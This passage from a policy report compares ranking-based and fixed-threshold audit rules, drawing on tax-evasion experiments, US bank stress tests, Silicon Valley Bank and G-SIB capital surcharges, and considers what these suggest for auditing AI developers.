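All three targeted rules produced more compliance than random audits, but the gain was much smaller than the theory predicted. The simple comparisons showed no significant difference between the ranking and either cut-off (p = 0.43 for the cut-off at 750 and p = 0.16 for 500). These tests treated each student's 20 decisions as if they came from different people, which usually makes a difference look more certain than it is.

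The researchers then used a regression to adjust for income, gender, attitudes to risk and tax, and other factors, and allowed for the repeated decisions. Students facing the cut-off at 750 reported 8.5 percentage points less of their income than those facing the ranking, a significant difference (p = 0.012). Those facing the cut-off at 500 reported 3.6 points more than those facing the ranking, but that could easily have been chance.

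The paper's main finding, that the ranking beat the theoretically optimal cut-off, therefore depends on the adjustments. The adjustment for students' attitudes is questionable because they answered the attitude questions after the game, so the rule they had just played under may have influenced their answers. The evidence that rankings beat cut-offs in general is weaker still, because the ranking never significantly outperformed the cut-off at 500.

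The optimal cut-off probably did badly because it gave students so little reason to be honest. With a one-third chance of an audit and a threefold penalty, lying and honesty have the same average payoff. Students who earned 750 yen or less reported truthfully only 37 per cent of the time. Under the other cut-off, hiding 100 yen cost 30 yen on average and saved only 20, and students who earned up to 500 yen reported truthfully 52 per cent of the time. A regulator that uses an absolute rule should therefore probably set the chance of an audit well above the break-even level, even if that means covering fewer people.

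The three rules may also have led to different numbers of audits. The ranking always leads to one audit per group, but the cut-offs average one only if students report what the theory predicts. If all four students in a group had reported less than the cut-off, the average would have been 1.33 audits with the cut-off at 750 and 2 with the cut-off at 500. Many students reported less than predicted, so the second cut-off may have matched the ranking partly because it led to more audits.

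The ranking increased compliance most when incomes were low. In the bottom quarter of incomes, the share of income that students reported was 16 percentage points higher under the ranking than under the cut-off at 750, while in the third quarter there was almost no difference. Kamijo and colleagues describe the cut-off as better in the top quarter, but their printed estimate of its advantage, 2.3 points with a standard error of 6.4, is far too imprecise to support that.

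A stronger argument for the ranking is that it needs less information. An authority has to know how incomes are distributed to set the best cut-off, but it can audit the lowest reporter without knowing anything about the distribution. The relative rule had the same advantage in the earlier example where every risk score was too low.

According to Tan and Yim (2011), in *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, a 1993 experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee found that a cut-off deterred evasion better than either random audits or rules based on a taxpayer's past record. The experiment did not test a ranking.

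### Ranking people by what they declare or by what they hide

An authority that ranks people by declared income cannot tell a poor honest person from a rich evader who reports the same amount. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (Fišar, Krčál, Špalek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters.

The 200 participants, mostly students in Brno in the Czech Republic, received an income between 0 and 200 koruna (CZK) in each of 30 rounds. The tax was 60 per cent, and anyone caught hiding income lost all of it, so reporting honestly earns at least as much on average as hiding income if the chance of an audit is at least 60 per cent.

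One treatment gave everyone a 40 per cent chance of an audit. The other two put people in fixed groups of five and adjusted the 40 per cent up or down, depending on how each person compared with the other four. The average number of audits stayed the same. In the treatment without a signal, the chance was

0.4 − 0.004 × (own declared income − the others' average declared income)

In the treatment with a signal, the authority had some evidence of true income and could estimate how much each person was hiding. The chance was

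0.4 + 0.004 × (own hidden income − the others' average hidden income)

The formula uses the true amount hidden. Selection is still partly a matter of chance, which stands in for errors in the authority's estimates.

For example, suppose one person earns 40 CZK and declares all of it, while another earns 160 CZK and declares 100. If the others in each group declare 65 on average, the first formula gives the honest person a 50 per cent chance of an audit and the evader a 26 per cent chance. If the others hide 30 on average, the second formula gives the honest person a 28 per cent chance and the evader a 52 per cent chance.

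These averages cover the last 15 rounds, when people had had time to learn the game. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in income after tax and penalties, and is higher when incomes are less equal.

| Rule | Income declared (CZK) | Expected revenue per person (CZK) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking with a signal of true income | 70.9 | 55.4 | 0.293 |
| Ranking on declarations alone | 63.5 | 52.5 | 0.347 |
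| Random audits | 52.9 | 50.9 | 0.363 |

Both rankings made people declare significantly more than random audits did. Without the signal, however, poorer people faced more audits, and neither revenue nor inequality differed significantly from their levels under random audits. Much of the benefit of greater honesty was lost because the audits fell on people who had little to hide. With the signal, richer people faced more audits, and revenue was significantly higher than under random audits or the ranking without the signal.

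The difference in declared income between the two rankings was only marginally significant at first (p = 0.077). It became clearer (p = 0.011) when the researchers adjusted for the incomes people had received, because the group with the signal had, by chance, received slightly lower incomes.

Fišar and colleagues recommend that authorities spend money on learning more about true incomes before ranking anyone, or at least on grouping people with similar incomes. They note that tax authorities already do much of this with reports from employers, so the unfairness in their experiment would be smaller in practice. The unfairness would matter most for income that nobody else reports, such as the earnings of small businesses.

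The experiment had no cut-off treatment, so it does not show whether an absolute rule would have done better. A cut-off based only on declared income shares the problem of concentrating audits on people who declare little. In Kamijo and colleagues' version, only people who report less than 750 yen risk an audit, and they include every honest person whose income is below that amount.

### What if everyone reports the same low income?

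A ranking detects people who differ from the rest. If everyone reports the same low income, nobody stands out.

Suppose all four members of a group in Kamijo and colleagues' game earn 1,000 yen and agree to report zero. The computer breaks the tie at random, so each has a one-quarter chance of paying a 600-yen penalty. All four gain from the agreement, because the penalty costs each of them 150 yen on average, while an honest report would cost 200 yen in tax.

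But the agreement is hard to keep. A member who secretly reports 10 yen instead of zero pays 2 yen in tax and has no risk of an audit. If the others expect this, they will report 20 yen, and then 30. When everyone knows that the incomes are equal, this competition continues until the reports are almost honest. The ranking can therefore produce widespread evasion or near-perfect honesty from the same people with the same number of audits, depending on whether they trust one another.

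Agreements like this make no difference under a cut-off as long as the authority can carry out every audit the rule requires, because each person's chance of an audit then depends only on their own report. But if all four report zero under the cut-off at 500, the authority needs two audits instead of one. If it has staff for only one, each person's chance of an audit falls from one-half to one-quarter, and evasion becomes profitable again.

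Alm and McKee (2004), in *Tax compliance as a coordination game*, studied a ranking in groups whose members all had the same income and knew it. The further a report fell below the group's average, the more likely it was to be audited. A taxpayer who wanted to cheat therefore had to guess how much the others would cheat. According to Tan and Yim's summary, the ranking deterred evasion best when combined with some random audits. This makes sense because random audits add to the risk people face when they all report the same low income.

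An authority can also respond when reports are suspiciously alike. In Sanchez-Villalba's model, everyone in a trade has a good year or everyone has a bad one. If some people report high incomes, the authority knows that the year was good and audits everyone who reported a low income. If all the reports are low, it cannot tell honest people in a bad year from evaders in a good one. Its best response then depends on how common good years are and how much it minds missing evaders compared with auditing honest people. If 70 per cent of years are good, it should audit everyone when missed evasion has more than 30 per cent of the weight in its decision, and nobody when it has less.

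Taxpayers do not know exactly how tough the authority is, which makes it riskier for them to evade together. In Sanchez-Villalba's model, this uncertainty usually means that some people evade and others do not, as in real tax systems. The model assumes, though, that the authority has enough staff to audit the whole group.

### A fixed number of audits

Tan and Yim studied a tax authority with a fixed audit capacity. In their experiment, 192 students at Tilburg University played 30 rounds in groups of eight, which the computer changed every round. Each student had an income of either €25 or €10 and reported one of the two. A student with the high income could save €10 in tax by reporting the low one, but if caught had to pay the €10 plus a €10 fine. Such a student would therefore keep more money on average by reporting honestly if the chance of an audit was above one-half.

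In one treatment, the computer audited each low report with a 40 per cent chance. In another, it audited at most two low reports per group, chosen at random if there were more. The second rule, which does not rank people, is still relative in that a person's chance of an audit depends on how many others report a low income. That chance falls from 100 per cent with one or two low reports to 25 per cent with eight.

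When half of the students on average had high incomes, the two rules worked about equally well. High earners under-reported 61 per cent of the time with the 40 per cent chance and 57 per cent with the fixed number, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.39). The fixed number used fewer audits, exactly two per group in each round compared with an average of 2.6 under the 40 per cent chance, according to an earlier version of the work, *Deterrence Effects of Auditing Rules* (Tan and Yim, 2010). An authority using the 40 per cent chance would also need enough staff for up to eight audits, but would on average use only about a third of that capacity.

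In a third treatment, nine out of ten students on average had high incomes, and the limit stayed at two audits. Because so few students had genuinely low incomes, a high earner who cheated alone would have about a 95 per cent chance of being audited. If all the high earners cheated, the chance would fall to 25 per cent. In theory, universal honesty and universal cheating were therefore both stable outcomes, and the students would have been better off if they all cheated.

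Participants moved towards honesty instead of collective evasion. High earners under-reported only 34 per cent of the time, and 26 per cent in the last ten rounds. This suggests that people do not easily start evading together when they cannot talk and keep meeting new partners, even if the whole group would profit from it.

The effect of past audits is less clear. Under the fixed number, students who had just been caught were less likely to cheat the next time they had a high income, but under the constant 40 per cent chance, being caught made no significant difference. In Fišar and colleagues' experiment, however, people declared about 4.6 CZK less after an audit. They think people may have believed that a second audit was unlikely so soon. They also note that field studies usually find that taxpayers become more honest after an audit.

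### Firms that compete with each other

Unlike the taxpayers in these experiments, companies can directly affect one another's results. *Tax compliance and firms' strategic interdependence* (Bayer and Cowell, 2009) argues that a well-designed audit rule for competing firms could bring a "double dividend" by changing both their honesty and their decisions in the market. The tax authority would look more closely at a firm that declares a low profit compared with its competitors. A firm that expands its output takes profit from its rival, which then has to declare less or lie more, and so attracts more suspicion. In the theory, both firms therefore produce more than they otherwise would, which benefits their customers.

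Bayer (2022), in *The double dividend of relative auditing*, tested this in the laboratory, because no authority could easily assign different audit rules to identical industries. Relative auditing reduced evasion and increased output. However, further experiments showed that output rose for a different reason than the theory gives, so the result is a less reliable guide to industries that work differently from the one in the experiment.

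Higher output is not necessarily a benefit in AI. If relative auditing encouraged developers to release models faster to weaken their rivals, it could increase the risks that the audits were meant to control. Bayer's experiments do not test this, but they show that a selection rule can affect how firms compete as well as how honestly they report.

Experiments on pollution raise a related problem. In Gangadharan, Cason and Friesen (2015), *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, firms that appeared to under-report more were more likely to be inspected. As the theory predicted, they reported more than firms inspected at random. But the theory also predicts that their actual output will not change. A regulator could therefore receive more honest reports while the activity remains just as harmful.

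What firms know about each other may change this. *Inter-firm Information and Competitive Audit Mechanisms*, the registration of a later experiment, predicts from theory that if firms know nothing about each other's emissions, competitive audits improve reporting but leave emissions the same. If firms know everything about each other's emissions, competitive audits should also bring emissions to the best level for society, which random audits cannot do.

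### What carries over to AI developers

The results apply most directly to scores that developers report themselves, such as training compute. A developer, like a taxpayer, may gain by reporting too little. In the tax experiments, a low report saves tax but makes an audit more likely. Today's AI laws treat low reports differently. Under the Illinois law, a developer that reports compute or revenue below the thresholds avoids both the extra duties and the annual audit. To get the deterrent effect in the theory, a regulator would also have to check some of the developers that report values below the thresholds. A rule that audited only the top few developers by reported compute would also let developers avoid an audit by underreporting.

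If developers rated their own risk, a ranking could penalise honesty, because a developer that reported a serious weakness would rank as riskier than a rival that hid a worse one. The Czech experiment suggests that independent evidence, such as outside tests or records from cloud-computing providers, would help a regulator target its audits at what developers hide.

In the experiments, an audit also always reveals the truth, which is much less likely when auditors are looking for dangerous abilities in an AI model. Suppose audits in Kamijo and colleagues' game caught only half of the evaders they examined. To make honesty pay, the chance of an audit would have to double to two-thirds. With the same number of audits, the optimal cut-off would fall from 750 to 375 yen, and the highest income at which honesty pays under the ranking would fall from 306 to about 126 yen. Both rules would become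 much weaker, and the ranking would weaken proportionally more.

The penalties may also be too small to deter violations. Evaders in the Japanese experiment paid three times the tax they owed. The Illinois law's maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeated violation could be far less than a leading developer would gain by releasing a model a few weeks earlier. If so, even a developer certain of being audited might break the law, unless the published findings would damage its reputation or lead to further action.

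Collusion is harder to judge, because the experiments mostly used conditions that made colluding difficult. Kamijo and colleagues banned communication and, like Tan and Yim, changed the groups every round. But leading AI developers are few, know each other well and will deal with the same regulators for years. They could agree on a way of measuring risk that gave them all similarly low scores. If one developer broke the agreement, the others could punish it by breaking the agreement too in the next round.

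Repeated contact alone does not seem to be enough for collusion. Fišar and colleagues kept the same groups of five together for 30 rounds, and people still declared more than they did under random audits. In the first experiment in Hannan, Towry and Zhang (2013), participants competed for rewards based on their rank. Letting them observe one another made them work harder, because they did not try to collude.

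Laboratory results may still make collusion look less likely than it is. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, note that collusion usually collapses in market experiments with three or more firms, yet real industries of that size sometimes collude. In their own experiment, even four firms colluded more when managers delegated production decisions to subordinates and gave them informal nudges. AI companies have this kind of chain of command, unlike students playing alone at a computer.

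Dealing with the same companies repeatedly can also help the regulator. *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu, 2015) proposes a rule under which companies compete to avoid being targeted for future audits. A developer that ranked badly one year would face closer attention the next, so it would risk more than the fine for a single violation. But if all the developers agreed to report the same low risk, this rule would give the regulator no more basis for choosing among them than the simpler rankings do.

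## What do bank stress tests show about a fixed pass mark?

Bank supervisors, like AI regulators, deal with the same few large companies year after year. Since 2009 the US Federal Reserve has run stress tests on the country's largest banks, estimating how much capital each would have left after a severe recession. The pass mark is a fixed number. More than half of the banks fell short of it in 2009, and none did in 2026.

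### How a stress test works

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes it as a guard against uncertainty. The main measure today is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is the strongest kind of capital, mostly share capital and retained profits, divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

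The test begins with a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, set out in the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026), unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices fall by 58 per cent. The Federal Reserve runs the scenario and each bank's own data through its models, which project losses over nine quarters. These losses vary widely by type of lending. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) gives projected losses of 17.1 per cent on credit card balances and 1.5 per cent on ordinary domestic mortgages.

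The models also project what each bank would earn during the recession. The Federal Reserve calculates the bank's capital ratio for each of nine quarters and compares the lowest with a minimum of 4.5 per cent.

Take a bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12 per cent. If by the worst quarter it has lost $9 billion and earned $4 billion, it has $7 billion left. Its ratio is 7 per cent and it passes. With losses of $12 billion it would have only $4 billion left, and would fall short. (This leaves out tax, dividends and changes in the bank's assets.)

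Bank stress tests use two thresholds. The first decides which banks take the test, and a Federal Reserve notice on the 2026 scenarios gives it as $100 billion in assets. In the terms used for AI audits, this is the selection rule. Size is a weak guide to how likely a bank is to fail, but a better guide to how much damage its failure would do. The second threshold, the 4.5 per cent minimum, is the standard that supervisors apply during the test. It also works as a second selection rule, because it picks out the banks that need further action.

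The smallest class of banks above the size threshold generally takes the test every other year, which is why 22 banks took it in 2025 and 32 in 2026, according to the background chapter of the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026). The four banks with the lowest results in 2026 all belong to that class.

### When the whole field was at risk

The first test, conducted during a financial crisis, covered 19 banking companies that held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. When the Federal Reserve released the results, it acknowledged that all 19 already met the ordinary capital standards. Supervisors wanted to know whether the companies would still be strong if the recession turned out worse than expected. They required, among other things, that common equity be at least 4 per cent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010.

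Ten of the 19 banks fell short. According to a Federal Reserve (2009) speech, they needed a total of $185 billion in capital but had already raised or arranged the equivalent of $110 billion, leaving about $75 billion to raise. The Dallas Fed (2009) reported that the ten had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion by November.

A relative rule would have done much worse with that group of banks. A rule to act on the weakest quarter would have picked about five banks and left five others short of capital. The fixed mark also let regulators work out how much each bank had to raise, which they could not have done from a ranking.

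Failing more than half of the banks worked in 2009 partly because the government was ready for it. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any tested bank that could not raise it privately. Supervisors also had enough staff to assign more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists to the tests, or about eight per bank. An equally large exercise for AI would occupy a good part of the existing safety-evaluation workforce.

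The Federal Reserve designed its 2020 test before the pandemic began, so it added a "sensitivity analysis" of three possible recessions. In the worst of them, large banks would have lost about $700 billion. Banking Dive reported that most would have remained well capitalised, while several would have come close to the minimum.

The Federal Reserve nevertheless restricted payouts by all of them. It banned share repurchases in the third quarter, capped dividends at their second-quarter level and limited them further based on recent earnings. The repurchase ban was substantial because repurchases had made up about 70 per cent of large banks' payouts to shareholders in recent years (Federal Reserve, 2020). Every large bank also had to submit a new capital plan. In a second Federal Reserve (2020) statement, its vice chair Randal Quarles noted that supervisors had never used this power in ten years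 of stress testing.

In 2020 the size threshold, not the pass mark, decided which banks faced limits, because every bank above the threshold got the same treatment. This was reasonable when supervisors had little confidence in any one bank's projected ratio and a strong bank only had to hold on to its profits for a while. It also avoided singling out individual banks in a crisis, when investors and depositors may take a dividend cut at one bank as a sign that it is about to fail.

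### When everyone passes

Recent tests have had the opposite result. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined ratio fell from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent, and all 32 stayed above the minimum (Federal Reserve, 2026). That fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than the 1.8 points in 2025 and the 2.8 points in 2024 reported in American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

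No bank came close to failing. First Citizens had the lowest ratio, at 6.7 per cent, and 28 of the 32 banks had ratios more than twice the minimum. The table shows, from the published results, how many banks would have fallen short of a higher mark.

| Pass mark | Banks below it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 4.5% (actual) | 0 |
| 7% | 1 |
| 9% | 4 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 11% | 18 |

Raising the pass mark from 9 to 10 per cent would increase the number of failing banks from a handful to two-fifths of those tested. A supervisor could choose 9 per cent to find a manageable number of weak banks, but setting the mark to produce a certain number of failures is a relative aim. A rule that always acted on the weakest quarter would have picked eight banks in 2026, however sound they were, with three banks tied for eighth place.

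Banks have become safer over the long run. In a speech quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and formerly its vice chair for supervision, said that large banks' capital ratios rose from 5 per cent at the time of the crisis to 12 per cent or more. He credits the stress test with part of the rise. But most of the increase came in the first years after the crisis. The combined ratio has since stayed roughly level for a decade, and in 2025 it fell from 13.2 to 12.8 per cent. More capital therefore explains why banks pass, but not why the projected fall has shrunk since 2024.

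The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* (2026) attributes the 2026 result to higher assumed interest rates rather than better loan quality. The Federal Reserve's breakdown partly supports this. Projected loan losses grew, but so did projected interest income, because rates fell less in the new scenario and because banks had earned more in 2025. The ten-year government bond rate fell by 1.8 percentage points in the new scenario, compared with 3.3 in the previous year's.

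These assumptions about income matter as much as the losses. Over the nine quarters, the 32 banks would lose $708 billion and earn $719 billion before those losses. If they earned a tenth less, they would end with about $72 billion less before tax. That is roughly 0.6 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, and more than a third of the projected fall in their capital ratio.

The Federal Reserve considers the 2025 and 2026 scenarios similar in severity. Economic output fell less in the 2026 scenario (4.6 per cent instead of 7.8), but commercial property prices fell more (39 per cent instead of 30), as did share prices (58 per cent instead of 50). The comparison is also rough because ten more banks took part in 2026. Reg Report's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025) notes that the Federal Reserve attributed part of the small decline in 2025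 to unintended volatility in its models.

A fixed pass mark can become harder or easier to meet when the test changes. The 4.5 per cent minimum stays the same each year, but the scenario changes, partly by design. Unemployment in the scenario usually peaks at about 10 per cent, so the hypothetical rise is larger when the actual economy is strong. An absolute rule for AI could be affected in the same way. If a law set a threshold of 70 per cent on a test of hacking ability and the testers later changed the tasks, the level of ability needed to reach the threshold could change without anyone amending the law.

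### From pass or fail to a buffer

Until 2020, a bank that fell below the minimum could lose permission to pay its planned dividends. The Federal Reserve could also reject a bank's capital plan because of weaknesses in how the bank managed its risks. In March 2020 it replaced this with a "stress capital buffer", an amount that each bank must hold on top of the 4.5 per cent minimum all year round. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the smallest permitted buffer at 2.5 per cent. The most globally important banks have a further surcharge. The buffer for each bank is

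the larger of 2.5 and (starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)

with the dividends also measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets.

The Federal Reserve had several reasons for the change. Large banks had faced two overlapping sets of requirements, one for ordinary times and one for the test, and merging them cut the number of requirements from 13 to 8. The old test also assumed, unrealistically, that a bank would make all its planned payouts during a severe recession. And the new requirement varies with a bank's own risks, whereas the old test passed a bank at 4.6 per cent and failed one at 4.4 per cent.

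The 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer, for reasons explained below, but they illustrate how the formula works. The table leaves out dividends.

| Bank | Starting ratio | Lowest ratio | Fall | Minimum plus buffer | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Citizens | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | 22.6 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| PNC | 10.6 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

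DB USA would have by far the largest buffer of the three, even though its lowest ratio is more than twice that of First Citizens, because the buffer depends on how far a bank's ratio falls, not on where it ends up. But for both DB USA and First Citizens, the room to spare is exactly the lowest ratio minus 4.5. The new requirement still includes the old pass mark, but a bank that drops below its requirement now faces automatic limits on dividends, share repurchases and bonuses, and these limits tighten as the shortfall grows.

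The buffer also gives more banks a reason to improve their scores. Under pass or fail, a bank far above the line gained nothing from a few extra tenths of a point. Now almost any bank with a buffer above the 2.5 per cent floor can free up capital by reducing its projected fall, either by taking less risk or by learning what the models leave out.

### Silicon Valley Bank

A pass mark has no effect on a bank that has not taken the test. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, had never been through a Federal Reserve stress test when it failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, led by Barr, explains why the bank had not been tested.

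Before 2018, American law applied stricter rules, including yearly stress tests, to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. A law passed that year raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve decided to test most of those banks every other year. Silicon Valley Bank had just passed the $50 billion threshold, and the change exempted it from the stricter rules.

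Silicon Valley Bank's parent company tripled its assets from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The rules measured size by average assets over four quarters, and the company crossed the $100 billion threshold in 2021. A transition period kept it out of the 2022 stress test, and banks in its class were tested only in even years. Its first test would have been in 2024, about three years after it crossed the threshold and a year after the bank collapsed.

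These delays had sensible purposes. Averaging stops a bank from moving in and out of the rules' scope with every quarter's accounts, and a transition gives it time to build the systems it needs. But together they worked badly for a bank that was tripling in size, and fast growth is a warning sign. AI developers can grow even faster. Illinois has a much stricter deadline of 90 days for a first audit, but eligibility depends on the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue soared in January would not qualify until the following January.

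The usual stress test probably would not have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problem. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and these lost value as rates rose. By the end of 2022 the unrealised losses were about as large as its equity. The main stress scenarios in those years had interest rates falling, which would have raised the bonds' value. Banks of that class could also choose to leave unrealised losses on bonds out of their regulatory capital, and Silicon Valley Bank did.

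The bank therefore resembles both C and G in the earlier example of ten AI systems, because the selection rule left it out and the score would have understated its risk anyway. Supervisors knew about its weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

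### Should banks know the models in advance?

For years the Federal Reserve published only an outline of its stress test models because it believed banks would exploit the details. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, accept that secrecy deters gaming but show that it can also prevent loans that would benefit society, because a bank that does not know how the supervisor will treat a loan may refuse to make it.

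Supervisors face a trade-off between publishing their stress-test model and keeping it secret. Suppose a bank passes if its projected losses are no more than 6 per cent, and it can make two kinds of loan. In a recession, the first would lose 10 per cent of its value, but the model projects only 5. The second would lose 4 per cent, as the model projects. The first loan pays more interest, so if the model is public, the bank makes that loan and passes, but is in danger if a recession comes. If the model is secret, a cautious bank might make neither loan, even though the second is useful.

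The supervisor's third option is to publish the model and toughen the pass mark. If the bank could pass only with projected losses of 4.5 per cent or less, it would make the second loan and not the first. Leitner and Williams find that when a supervisor can choose the mark, keeping the model secret is the wrong policy if the supervisor is uncertain enough about what kind of bank it faces. In practice, nobody knows in advance on which loans the model underestimates losses, so a tougher mark also discourages some safe loans.

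Some evidence suggests that banks already adapt to the tests. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter on which the test was based, then reversed the increase. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014, so a bank could have predicted much of its result from the previous year's without seeing the models. This slightly weakens the case for keeping the models secret, since they were less secret than they seemed, but it also shows how easily a yearly test can become routine.

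The banks wanted far more openness. Their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, as Banking Dive reports, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and scenarios and invite comments on them. In a Federal Reserve (2025) press release, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, explained that the Board had made commitments "in an effort to avoid litigation" and that capital requirements should not escape "meaningful public scrutiny". The fairness argument is strong, because the test can require a bank to hold billions of dollars more in capital, and a bank that cannot see the model cannot show that it is wrong.

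Barr voted against the proposals and gave ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). The most important is that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If many banks do this, they will all own the same assets, and one error in a model could endanger the whole system. Barr also expects requirements to ratchet down, because banks will complain about every assumption that raises their requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them. The decision is also hard to undo, since nobody can make a published model secret again.

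The two sides also disagree about how much the changes would affect capital. The Board estimated that its changes would not materially alter total capital requirements. Barr calculated that the new loss models, applied to 2024 or 2025, would have raised projected ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion of capital. The Board expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because that model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic.

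Publishing the scenario early gives banks a simpler way to improve their results. The 2026 scenario went out for comment in October 2025, but the test used the banks' accounts for 31 December, so a bank could have spent two months rearranging its investments to fit the scenario. Cook (2026) called this "a window to change their answers to score better" in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*. The Board removed most of the incentive by freezing every bank's buffer until 2027, which is why the 2026 results had no effect on requirements. Barr (2026) dissented from the freeze as well, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that it left buffers at outdated levels.

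A lasting remedy would be to test banks on accounts from before the scenario comes out. A Federal Reserve (2025) staff memo proposed moving the date of those accounts to 30 September. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks, and other trade groups opposed this in a joint letter, arguing that it would make the projections more volatile and cause operational difficulties. They also wanted the Federal Reserve Board to seek comments on every model change, not just material ones.

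The Board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments on scenarios and material model changes every year, and will average each bank's last two results. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that averaging begins in 2028 and that the Board expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half. Averaging alone could do that if results varied independently from year to year, because a two-year average would then change by half as much as a single result. But averaging also delays the response to a change in risk. If a bank's projected fall increased from 3 points to 5, its buffer would rise by only one point in the first year.

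Supporters of disclosure think that examiners can deal with gaming by watching for changes in what banks own. Critics would rather loosen the link between the test and capital requirements. Barr favours higher minimum capital for everyone, with a stress test that no longer sets requirements and can be as unpredictable as supervisors like. Cook has similarly asked for extra exploratory scenarios, and Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official quoted by 鲍, also wants a flexible test that looks for weaknesses. Banks would have little to gain by gaming such a test, but it would carry no automatic penalty, so supervisors would have to act on what it found. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had 31 findings and did not act in time.

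## What happened when large banks were scored both against each other and on a fixed scale?

The largest American banks must hold extra capital on top of the buffer based on their stress tests. The Federal Reserve sets this surcharge by scoring each bank twice, once relative to other large banks around the world and once on a fixed scale. The two scores moved together until 2019. Over the next five years, the combined relative scores of these eight banks fell by 3 per cent, while their fixed-scale scores rose by 18 per cent.

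### One bank, two scores

The relative score comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards. The committee uses it to identify "global systemically important banks", or G-SIBs, whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains that the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail.

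The committee's sample includes the world's 75 largest banks, any others that were G-SIBs the year before, and any that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 indicators, such as its total exposures, the payments it handles and the face value of its derivatives contracts. For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the sample total and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300. It combines the indicators into five categories (size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity) and averages the five scores. A bank whose average reaches 130 is a G-SIB and must hold more capital, and the requirement rises every 100 points after that.

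Because the score is a share, growth that is common to all banks cancels out. Suppose bank A has exposures of €3 trillion, the sample has €100 trillion, and then every bank doubles in size:

before: 10,000 × 3 / 100 = 300

after: 10,000 × 6 / 200 = 300

If the world economy has not doubled as well, bank A's failure would now do more damage, but its score is the same.

The Federal Reserve added its fixed scale, known as method 2, in the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015). Method 2 uses most of the same indicators but divides them by fixed amounts, based on the global totals for 2012 and 2013. If the fixed amount for exposures is €100 trillion, the same example gives:

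before: 10,000 × 3 / 100 = 300

after: 10,000 × 6 / 100 = 600

If a real bank doubled in size, its total score under method 2 would less than double, because one part of the score would stay the same. That part covers short-term wholesale funding, which is money that a bank borrows briefly from other firms and may lose in a panic. Method 2 uses this instead of the category for how hard a bank is to replace. The current rule measures the funding as a ratio to the bank's own risk-weighted assets, so the ratio would not change if both doubled. This part makes up about 29 per cent of the eight banks' scores, so their combined score would rise by about 71 per cent.

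The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the method, says the Federal Reserve chose fixed amounts to give banks more certainty about how they could lower their surcharges. Only a bank's own activities affect its score under method 2, whereas under the relative method a bank's score can rise even as the bank shrinks, if other banks shrink faster. Hospitals near Medicare's 75th percentile have the same difficulty, because their ranking also depends on other hospitals' results.

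The United States scores its large banks both ways. The relative score determines which banks are global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), and each G-SIB must then meet the higher of the two capital surcharges calculated from the scores. The fixed scale currently determines the surcharge for all eight American G-SIBs, and its surcharges are on average about twice as high as those from the relative score.

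### A relative score with a fixed cut-off

The Basel Committee scores banks relative to each other but compares the scores with a fixed cut-off, so the number of banks selected can vary. The committee says the cut-off and the steps above it have been fixed since the end of 2012. Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below the cut-off, though the committee expects them to do this only in exceptional cases.

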